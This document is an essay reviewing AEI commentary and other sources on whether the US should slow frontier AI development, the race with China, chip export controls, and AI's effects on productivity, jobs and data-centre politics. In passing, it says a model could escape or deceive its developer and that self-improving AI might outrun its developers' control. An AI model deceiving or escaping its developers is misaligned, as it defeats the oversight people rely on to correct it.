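Howell answered the developers more directly in the AEIdeas post of 25 September, telling AI leaders to try solving the problem themselves before handing it to politicians.

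This argument has some merit. Amodei and Altman decide how much their companies spend on research and could cut that spending without asking anyone. Governments are also slow. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, that most institutions can't keep up with AI's progress. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes the leaders' September offers as commitments, and Howell could reasonably ask them to start keeping these before Congress acts.

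Competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. Suppose two companies each earn $20 billion a year. If only one delays its next model by six months, it loses a quarter of its customers, which costs it $5 billion a year. If both delay, neither loses customers to the other. Both might prefer a joint delay to a dangerous race, but neither wants to go first. Their investors, who are paying for expensive data centres, would also push them not to go first.

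The companies could agree to hold back their products, but they would risk breaking antitrust law, and the agreement wouldn't bind a third company that refused to join. The government could solve both problems by permitting the agreement or by imposing the same limit on everyone, so self-restraint soon depends on politicians. Howell prefers to manage risk in the industries that use AI, but that doesn't remove the difficulty, because a model can escape or deceive its developer before any industry has bought it.

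Leicht and Singer's point about slow institutions is also an argument for slowing AI development. If governments can't keep up with AI at its present speed, a slower pace would give them time to learn what they are regulating.

### Would slowing down mean losing to China?

On 15 September, AEI published Pethokoukis's "Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The next day, AEI published *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), by the foreign-policy historian Hal Brands. AEI published both as commentary, not as AEIdeas posts. According to AEI's summary, Brands argues that a country considering pausing or pacing AI development must "get serious about ensuring reciprocal Chinese restraint".

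The two headlines are compatible, since one can believe that losing would be terrible and that America can slow down without losing. But Brands accepts that a managed slowdown is possible, which is a real change from the 2023 post.

Pethokoukis has long written about AI as a race. RealClearPolicy's list of Pethokoukis's columns summarizes one from July 2025 with the line "second place is the first loser". Pethokoukis evidently thinks the US can try to win and still negotiate, since a May 2025 piece urged Washington to begin talking to China about what would follow AGI, according to a reader's notes on the site Personal Learnings.

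In his *Washington Post* column *The AI danger that matters most?*, longtime AEI fellow Marc Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, on why second place might be so bad. During the Cold War, a country that fell behind in missiles could build more of them. With AI, Brose says, the leader's models help to build better models, so a country that falls behind may never catch up.

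This is the best argument for racing, but its main premise also alarms people who want to slow down. If AI can improve itself so fast that no rival country can catch up, its own developers may struggle to keep up with it. Someone who finds Brose persuasive therefore has reason to fear American AI that nobody properly controls, as well as Chinese AI.

How much America can slow AI development without losing its lead depends on where that lead comes from. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times China's computing power for AI, which would take years to match. More computing power allows more AI researchers and more experiments at once. It also allows more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the armed forces, and pacing would not affect those uses. Investment figures from Brookings support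 this view. Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026.

A rough calculation illustrates both the strength of Parrack's argument and one of the objections Parrack considers. Suppose China has one unit of computing power for research and America has nine. If America halves its research effort, it still has 4.5 units to China's one. But American companies compete with each other. If four of them share the nine units equally, each has 2.25, and after the cut each has about 1.1. If the Chinese government then pooled all the country's chips in a single project, that project would have roughly as much computing power as each American company. America can slow down and stay ahead if it can also pool its resources when it has to, or if China can't. Staying ahead also depends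 on export controls that keep the best chips out of China.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers who, because of chip shortages and government policy, compete on things other than computing power. America could stay ahead at the frontier and still fall behind in other areas, such as using AI in factories, although limiting frontier research would have little direct effect on factory use.

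### Would China slow down too?

In 2023, *No to the AI Pause*, published by Faster, Please!, included the claim that "under no scenario" would China stop developing AI. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technologist Graylin calls the idea that China would race on if America slowed down "complete BS". Both claims are too certain, because a government's decision would depend on how dangerous it thought AI was, what it was offered, and whether it could check what the other side was doing.

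Brands wants restraint from China and wants America to stay ahead, but these aims conflict. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. Threats might get China to negotiate, but they might also convince its leaders that safety is a pretext for holding their country back. Smith would try to make those leaders afraid of the technology itself. If that worked, the agreement would be sturdier, because a government that fears its own AI has less reason to cheat.

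Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judge in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries have plenty to discuss but neither is ready to slow down yet. Brands's condition will therefore be hard to meet soon. The delay leaves time to work on verification, which both Brands and the sceptics of 2023 ought to want.

### Chips and Chinese models on the blog

AEIdeas's own posts on China are more practical than the argument about who wins. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (7 October), Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) calls America the world's supplier of advanced computing power and says it should export it, "just not to China". He therefore favours one kind of government restriction on AI, although the blog mostly distrusts such restrictions. The two positions can be reconciled because officials can count chips and stop them at a border, whereas the risks of an unreleased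 model are much harder to measure. But in June, Washington used export controls against Anthropic's models too, an example of what CFR calls "ad hoc legal contortions".

Fedasiuk's policy would make it easier for America to slow down. The fewer advanced chips China has, the more slowly America can develop AI without losing its lead, and the more America has to offer in a negotiation. Selling chips widely to other countries is risky because buyers could resell them or rent them to Chinese companies over the internet, so the policy would need checks on where the chips go and who uses them.

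*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026), another AEIdeas post, published on 1 October, predicts that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. If so, that would reduce the danger Swarztrauber described to Tews, that a Chinese model as capable as Mythos could appear online for anyone to use. American companies that build on free Chinese models would have to find alternatives. Foreign researchers would no longer be able to examine China's best models for themselves, and it would be harder to tell whether China was keeping a promise to slow down.

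## What do they expect AI to do to jobs and growth?

AEIdeas writers mostly expect AI to speed up economic growth and change many jobs without putting large numbers of people out of work, though they expect this to take a while. James Pethokoukis has made this case in a series of posts since September 2026. He treats AI as a *general-purpose technology*. People use such a technology across the whole economy, but it raises productivity, or output per hour of work, only after firms reorganise around it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four Federal Reserve economists, give three marks of a general-purpose technology in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*: it spreads widely, leads to further inventions, and keeps improving. They think AI appears to have all three.

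### Why the gains might come late

The usual example is electricity. At first, many factory owners put one large electric motor where the steam engine had stood and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Will Rinehart, an AEI senior fellow, told Congress that this reorganisation took decades. He also gave the less encouraging example of broadband internet, whose effect on growth has been much harder to find in the data.

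In *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI*, an AEIdeas post of 19 November, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote that businesses are still working out how to use AI productively in their daily operations. Eleven days later, in *AI at the Ground-Level for Business* (2026), he predicted that plenty of established firms would eventually learn, and that new ones would use AI from the start. Established firms are slowed down, he wrote in *The End of Work?* (2026), an article in his newsletter Faster, Please!, because although a programmer can start using an AI tool at once, the employer's lawyers and security staff have to approve it, managers have to find the money, and thousands of colleagues need training.

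Electricity may be a poor guide to how long AI adoption will take. An electric motor couldn't help anyone redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records. Pethokoukis expects adoption to get easier as the technology improves. If it gets much easier, the gains will come sooner, but workers will have less time to adjust.

Few people expect change so fast. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists, AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction). About 80% of each group expected life at the end of 2030 to be much as it is now. They answered in the spring, before Anthropic released Fable 5, and some may have changed their minds since.

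AI could also raise growth by speeding up research. In *AI's Early Impact on Science Productivity* (2026), an AEIdeas post of 16 September, Pethokoukis suggests that American productivity growth has slowed over the past half century partly because each advance now takes more people and money. In the best-known case, computer chips, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI did much of the research, growth could pick up even while most offices were slow to change. But discoveries would still have to be tested, manufactured and sold before they added to national income.

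### Growth so far

Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. Firms are adopting AI quickly, but most use it lightly or not at all. Pethokoukis was not surprised when a Fed paper reached this conclusion. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying* (2026), he predicts that businesses will be eager to tell everyone once their investments in AI pay off. Some will probably claim success sooner to justify heavy spending on AI, so national figures are a better test.

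By that test, large gains have yet to arrive. That is consistent with gains being delayed, but also with AI turning out like broadband. The theory of delayed gains needs a point at which their absence would count against it. A fair one would be several years in which most firms use AI heavily and productivity grows no faster than before.

That test can't begin yet. The light use of AI that Carollo and colleagues describe fits the theory of delayed gains, because firms that barely use a technology haven't reorganised around it. But light use doesn't show that heavier use will bring those gains.

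Building data centres has had a clearer effect on the economy than using AI. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how different the economy would be without the boom. It finds that construction has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of what they buy for it. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, including $700 million on imported equipment, the project directly adds $300 million to American GDP. Rising share prices have also made investors richer and readier to spend. Together, construction and higher share prices have raised GDP by about 0.6%.

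Furman's estimate leaves out any productivity gains from AI, and he calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". The estimate therefore can't be used to distinguish delayed gains from displacement, since both concern what happens when firms use AI. If the construction boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared, the effect on GDP would roughly reverse.

### How AI can raise or lower demand for a worker

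In *AI's Biggest Impact May Be Making Workers More Valuable*, posted on 25 June, Mark Jamison (2026) makes the blog's most direct case that workers will benefit. He draws on an AEI event where people from telecommunications, utilities, transport and finance described how they use AI. He concludes that AI automates tasks before it automates jobs, and that it is proving more useful as a complement to workers than as a replacement. At JPMorgan, AI reviews contracts that once took professionals thousands of hours, which frees lawyers for negotiation and judgement. He accepts that some people will lose their jobs.

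The post doesn't give the numbers that determine whether the bank will need as many lawyers. Suppose a law firm charges $100 an hour and a contract takes ten hours, six for a junior lawyer to review documents and four for a senior one to negotiate. The contract costs $1,000, and clients order 100 a month. AI then cuts the review to one hour, and the firm passes on the whole saving, so the price falls to $500.

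| Contracts ordered per month | Junior hours | Senior hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, before AI | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 150, with AI | 150 | 600 | 750 |
| 200, with AI | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 300, with AI | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |

The firm needs more total hours from its lawyers only if the lower price more than doubles its orders. Even if orders triple, the junior lawyers have half as much work as before. If AI could also negotiate, each contract would need only the one hour of review, and orders would have to rise tenfold to restore the original 1,000 hours.

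Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, distinguish technology that automates work from technology that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Jamison's examples include both. Duke Energy's system for finding gas leaks gives engineers information they didn't have before. Octopus Energy's system answers customers' emails and gets better satisfaction ratings than people do, but it doesn't obviously make the people who used to answer those emails more valuable. Jamison's witnesses were describing their own industries' projects, and few managers would describe planned redundancies at a public event.

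### Will there still be work?

Mostly outside the blog, Michael Strain has made AEI's broader argument that work will survive. In his *Project Syndicate* column *The Jobless AI Future Is Still a Long Way Off*, Strain (2023) replied to Elon Musk's prediction of a time when "no job is needed" and blamed such fears on zero-sum thinking. An AEIdeas post from the same week, AEI's *Work in a World of Abundance* (2023), sums up the alternative view that innovation creates wealth, wealth creates demand, and demand creates employment. Interviewed by Econofact (2024), Strain said that people can easily see which of today's tasks a new machine could do, but not the tasks that don't exist yet.

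Pethokoukis supports this in Faster, Please! with research by the economist David Autor and others, which found that about 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is strong evidence that economies create new kinds of work, but it covers more than eighty years and shows little about how individual workers fared in the meantime.

The argument is weakest at its last step, from demand to employment. Extra demand creates jobs when people can do the work better or more cheaply than machines, or when customers prefer a person. Earlier machines always left many such tasks, but an AI that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do might leave far fewer. In his column, Strain claimed only that technology would probably not end the need for workers in any timeframe relevant to people at the time, and models have improved a great deal since 2023.

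In a more recent answer, which Pethokoukis quotes in February 2026, Strain says "AI won't take all our jobs" if people want to contribute and business leaders can make productive use of two-thirds of American adults. That is probably right, but some of those jobs could still pay too little to live on. Pethokoukis expects richer customers to pay more for a human touch, as they already do for live music and personal trainers.

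On the blog he mostly writes about the nearer future. In *AI and Jobs* (2026), he forecasts disruption in a labour market with the kind of turnover workers already know. In *What Robot Trucks Tells About the Future of AI and Jobs* (2026), Pethokoukis recommends "extreme skepticism" towards forecasts of job losses that ignore real-world bottlenecks. Rinehart's testimony helps explain why trucks are a good example. A driver also loads and secures cargo, checks paperwork and talks to the dispatcher, so a truck that steers itself replaces only part of the job.

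If work did become scarce, the government might have to support people without it. Matt Weidinger argues against planning for this in a Washington Examiner op-ed, *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn't Gotten the Memo* (2026), which did not run on AEIdeas. Musk wants a "universal high income", and Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. In reply, Weidinger cites an April AEI poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which 75% favoured requiring non-disabled adults to work or look for work to receive welfare, and 22% opposed it.

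The poll shows that Americans like work requirements while jobs are available. It didn't cover what they would want if AI had made jobs hard to find. People may also see a dividend differently from welfare. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, whether or not they work, and the payment is popular.

### Who is losing work now?

Some researchers have found a pattern among young workers that resembles the invented law firm. *Did the Canaries Just Die?* (2025), an AEIdeas post, acknowledged that there was now quantitative evidence that AI may be affecting entry-level jobs for graduates. A second AEI post, *Learning by Doing* (2025), gives the main result of the study, by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford. Since 2022, employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had grown 13% less than that of their peers in less exposed fields, while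 employment of experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

This is consistent with AI displacing junior workers, but other causes could explain part of it, including overhiring during the pandemic. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature, and Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market as small and mixed. If firms are cutting junior posts, they may run short of experienced people later, because today's senior staff learned by doing junior work.

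SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, sees no "AI jobs apocalypse" but some evidence that AI may be reducing demand for young white-collar workers. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, but it is impossible to tell from that figure alone how much is due to AI and how much to a general shortage of openings. Human resources executives say they notice AI's effects more in merged roles and in posts that companies decide not to fill, which would be easy to miss in a count of layoffs. The churning labour market that Pethokoukis describes depends on people finding new jobs, which is harder for those who have never had one.

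Labour's share of national income, the part that employees receive as pay and benefits, is harder to interpret. Automation could lower it, but so could profits that are high for other reasons, and the share was declining long before chatbots existed. It can also fall while workers get richer. If output per hour rises by 2% and hourly pay by 1%, a share of 50% drops to about 49.5%. A falling share is therefore not enough to determine whether workers are being displaced or their gains are only delayed. Even if jobs are plentiful, workers may not receive an equal part of the gains.

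### Data centres and the voters

*Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings paper (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), estimates that American data centres will need about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. That is 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railways or electrification took. Five of the biggest technology companies will spend more on the buildout in 2026 than their operations bring in, so they increasingly rely on leases and borrowed money. About two-thirds of the cost of a typical site is computing equipment, which can become obsolete within years, so lenders can't wait as long for a return as a factory owner in 1910 could wait for a motor to pay off.

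One AEIdeas post from summer 2026, "AI Infrastructure Is a New Asset Class, and Washington Has Work to Do", blames the real bottleneck on policy left over from the last industrial era, according to AEI's summary. Another argues that the country with abundant, reliable and economical electricity will lead in AI, and that America should get that electricity from nuclear power. Reactors suit data centres because they run day and night, but take a long time to build. The two newest at Plant Vogtle in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and together supply roughly 2.2 gigawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the country to complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. New reactors could supply little of that power by then, but could matter a good deal afterwards.

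The boom in data centre construction is lifting the economy but has provoked heated opposition, according to Collyns (2026) in *Data Centers*, an article for the economics site Econofact. In *The AI Backlash Will Hurt the People Politicians Want to Help*, an AEIdeas post dated 7 December, Jamison and Haak (2026) write that candidates in both parties who once celebrated the jobs and tax revenue from data centres began restricting them as the 2026 elections approached. The candidates said they were protecting ordinary Americans from higher electricity bills, environmental damage and the growing influence of AI.

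Whether the objection about bills is right depends on how a state sets electricity prices. Suppose a utility with a million household customers spends $500 million on power lines for a new data centre. If households pay, each owes $500, or $25 a year over twenty years before interest. If the data centre pays for the lines and helps fund the existing grid, household bills could fall. A state that required data centres to pay could keep the tax revenue and protect its residents, so Jamison and Haak have a reasonable case against blanket restrictions in states with that rule.

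Environmental damage has to be judged separately, site by site. A town with a water shortage or a row of gas turbines next to a school has good reason to refuse a data centre, whatever AI does for the national economy. Furman's estimate also gives voters some reason to doubt promises of prosperity, since much of the money goes abroad to pay for equipment. Pethokoukis may be right that the larger gains will come with time, but people who live near a data centre are affected well before then. They would have a better reason to accept one if the developer paid for any harm from the start.
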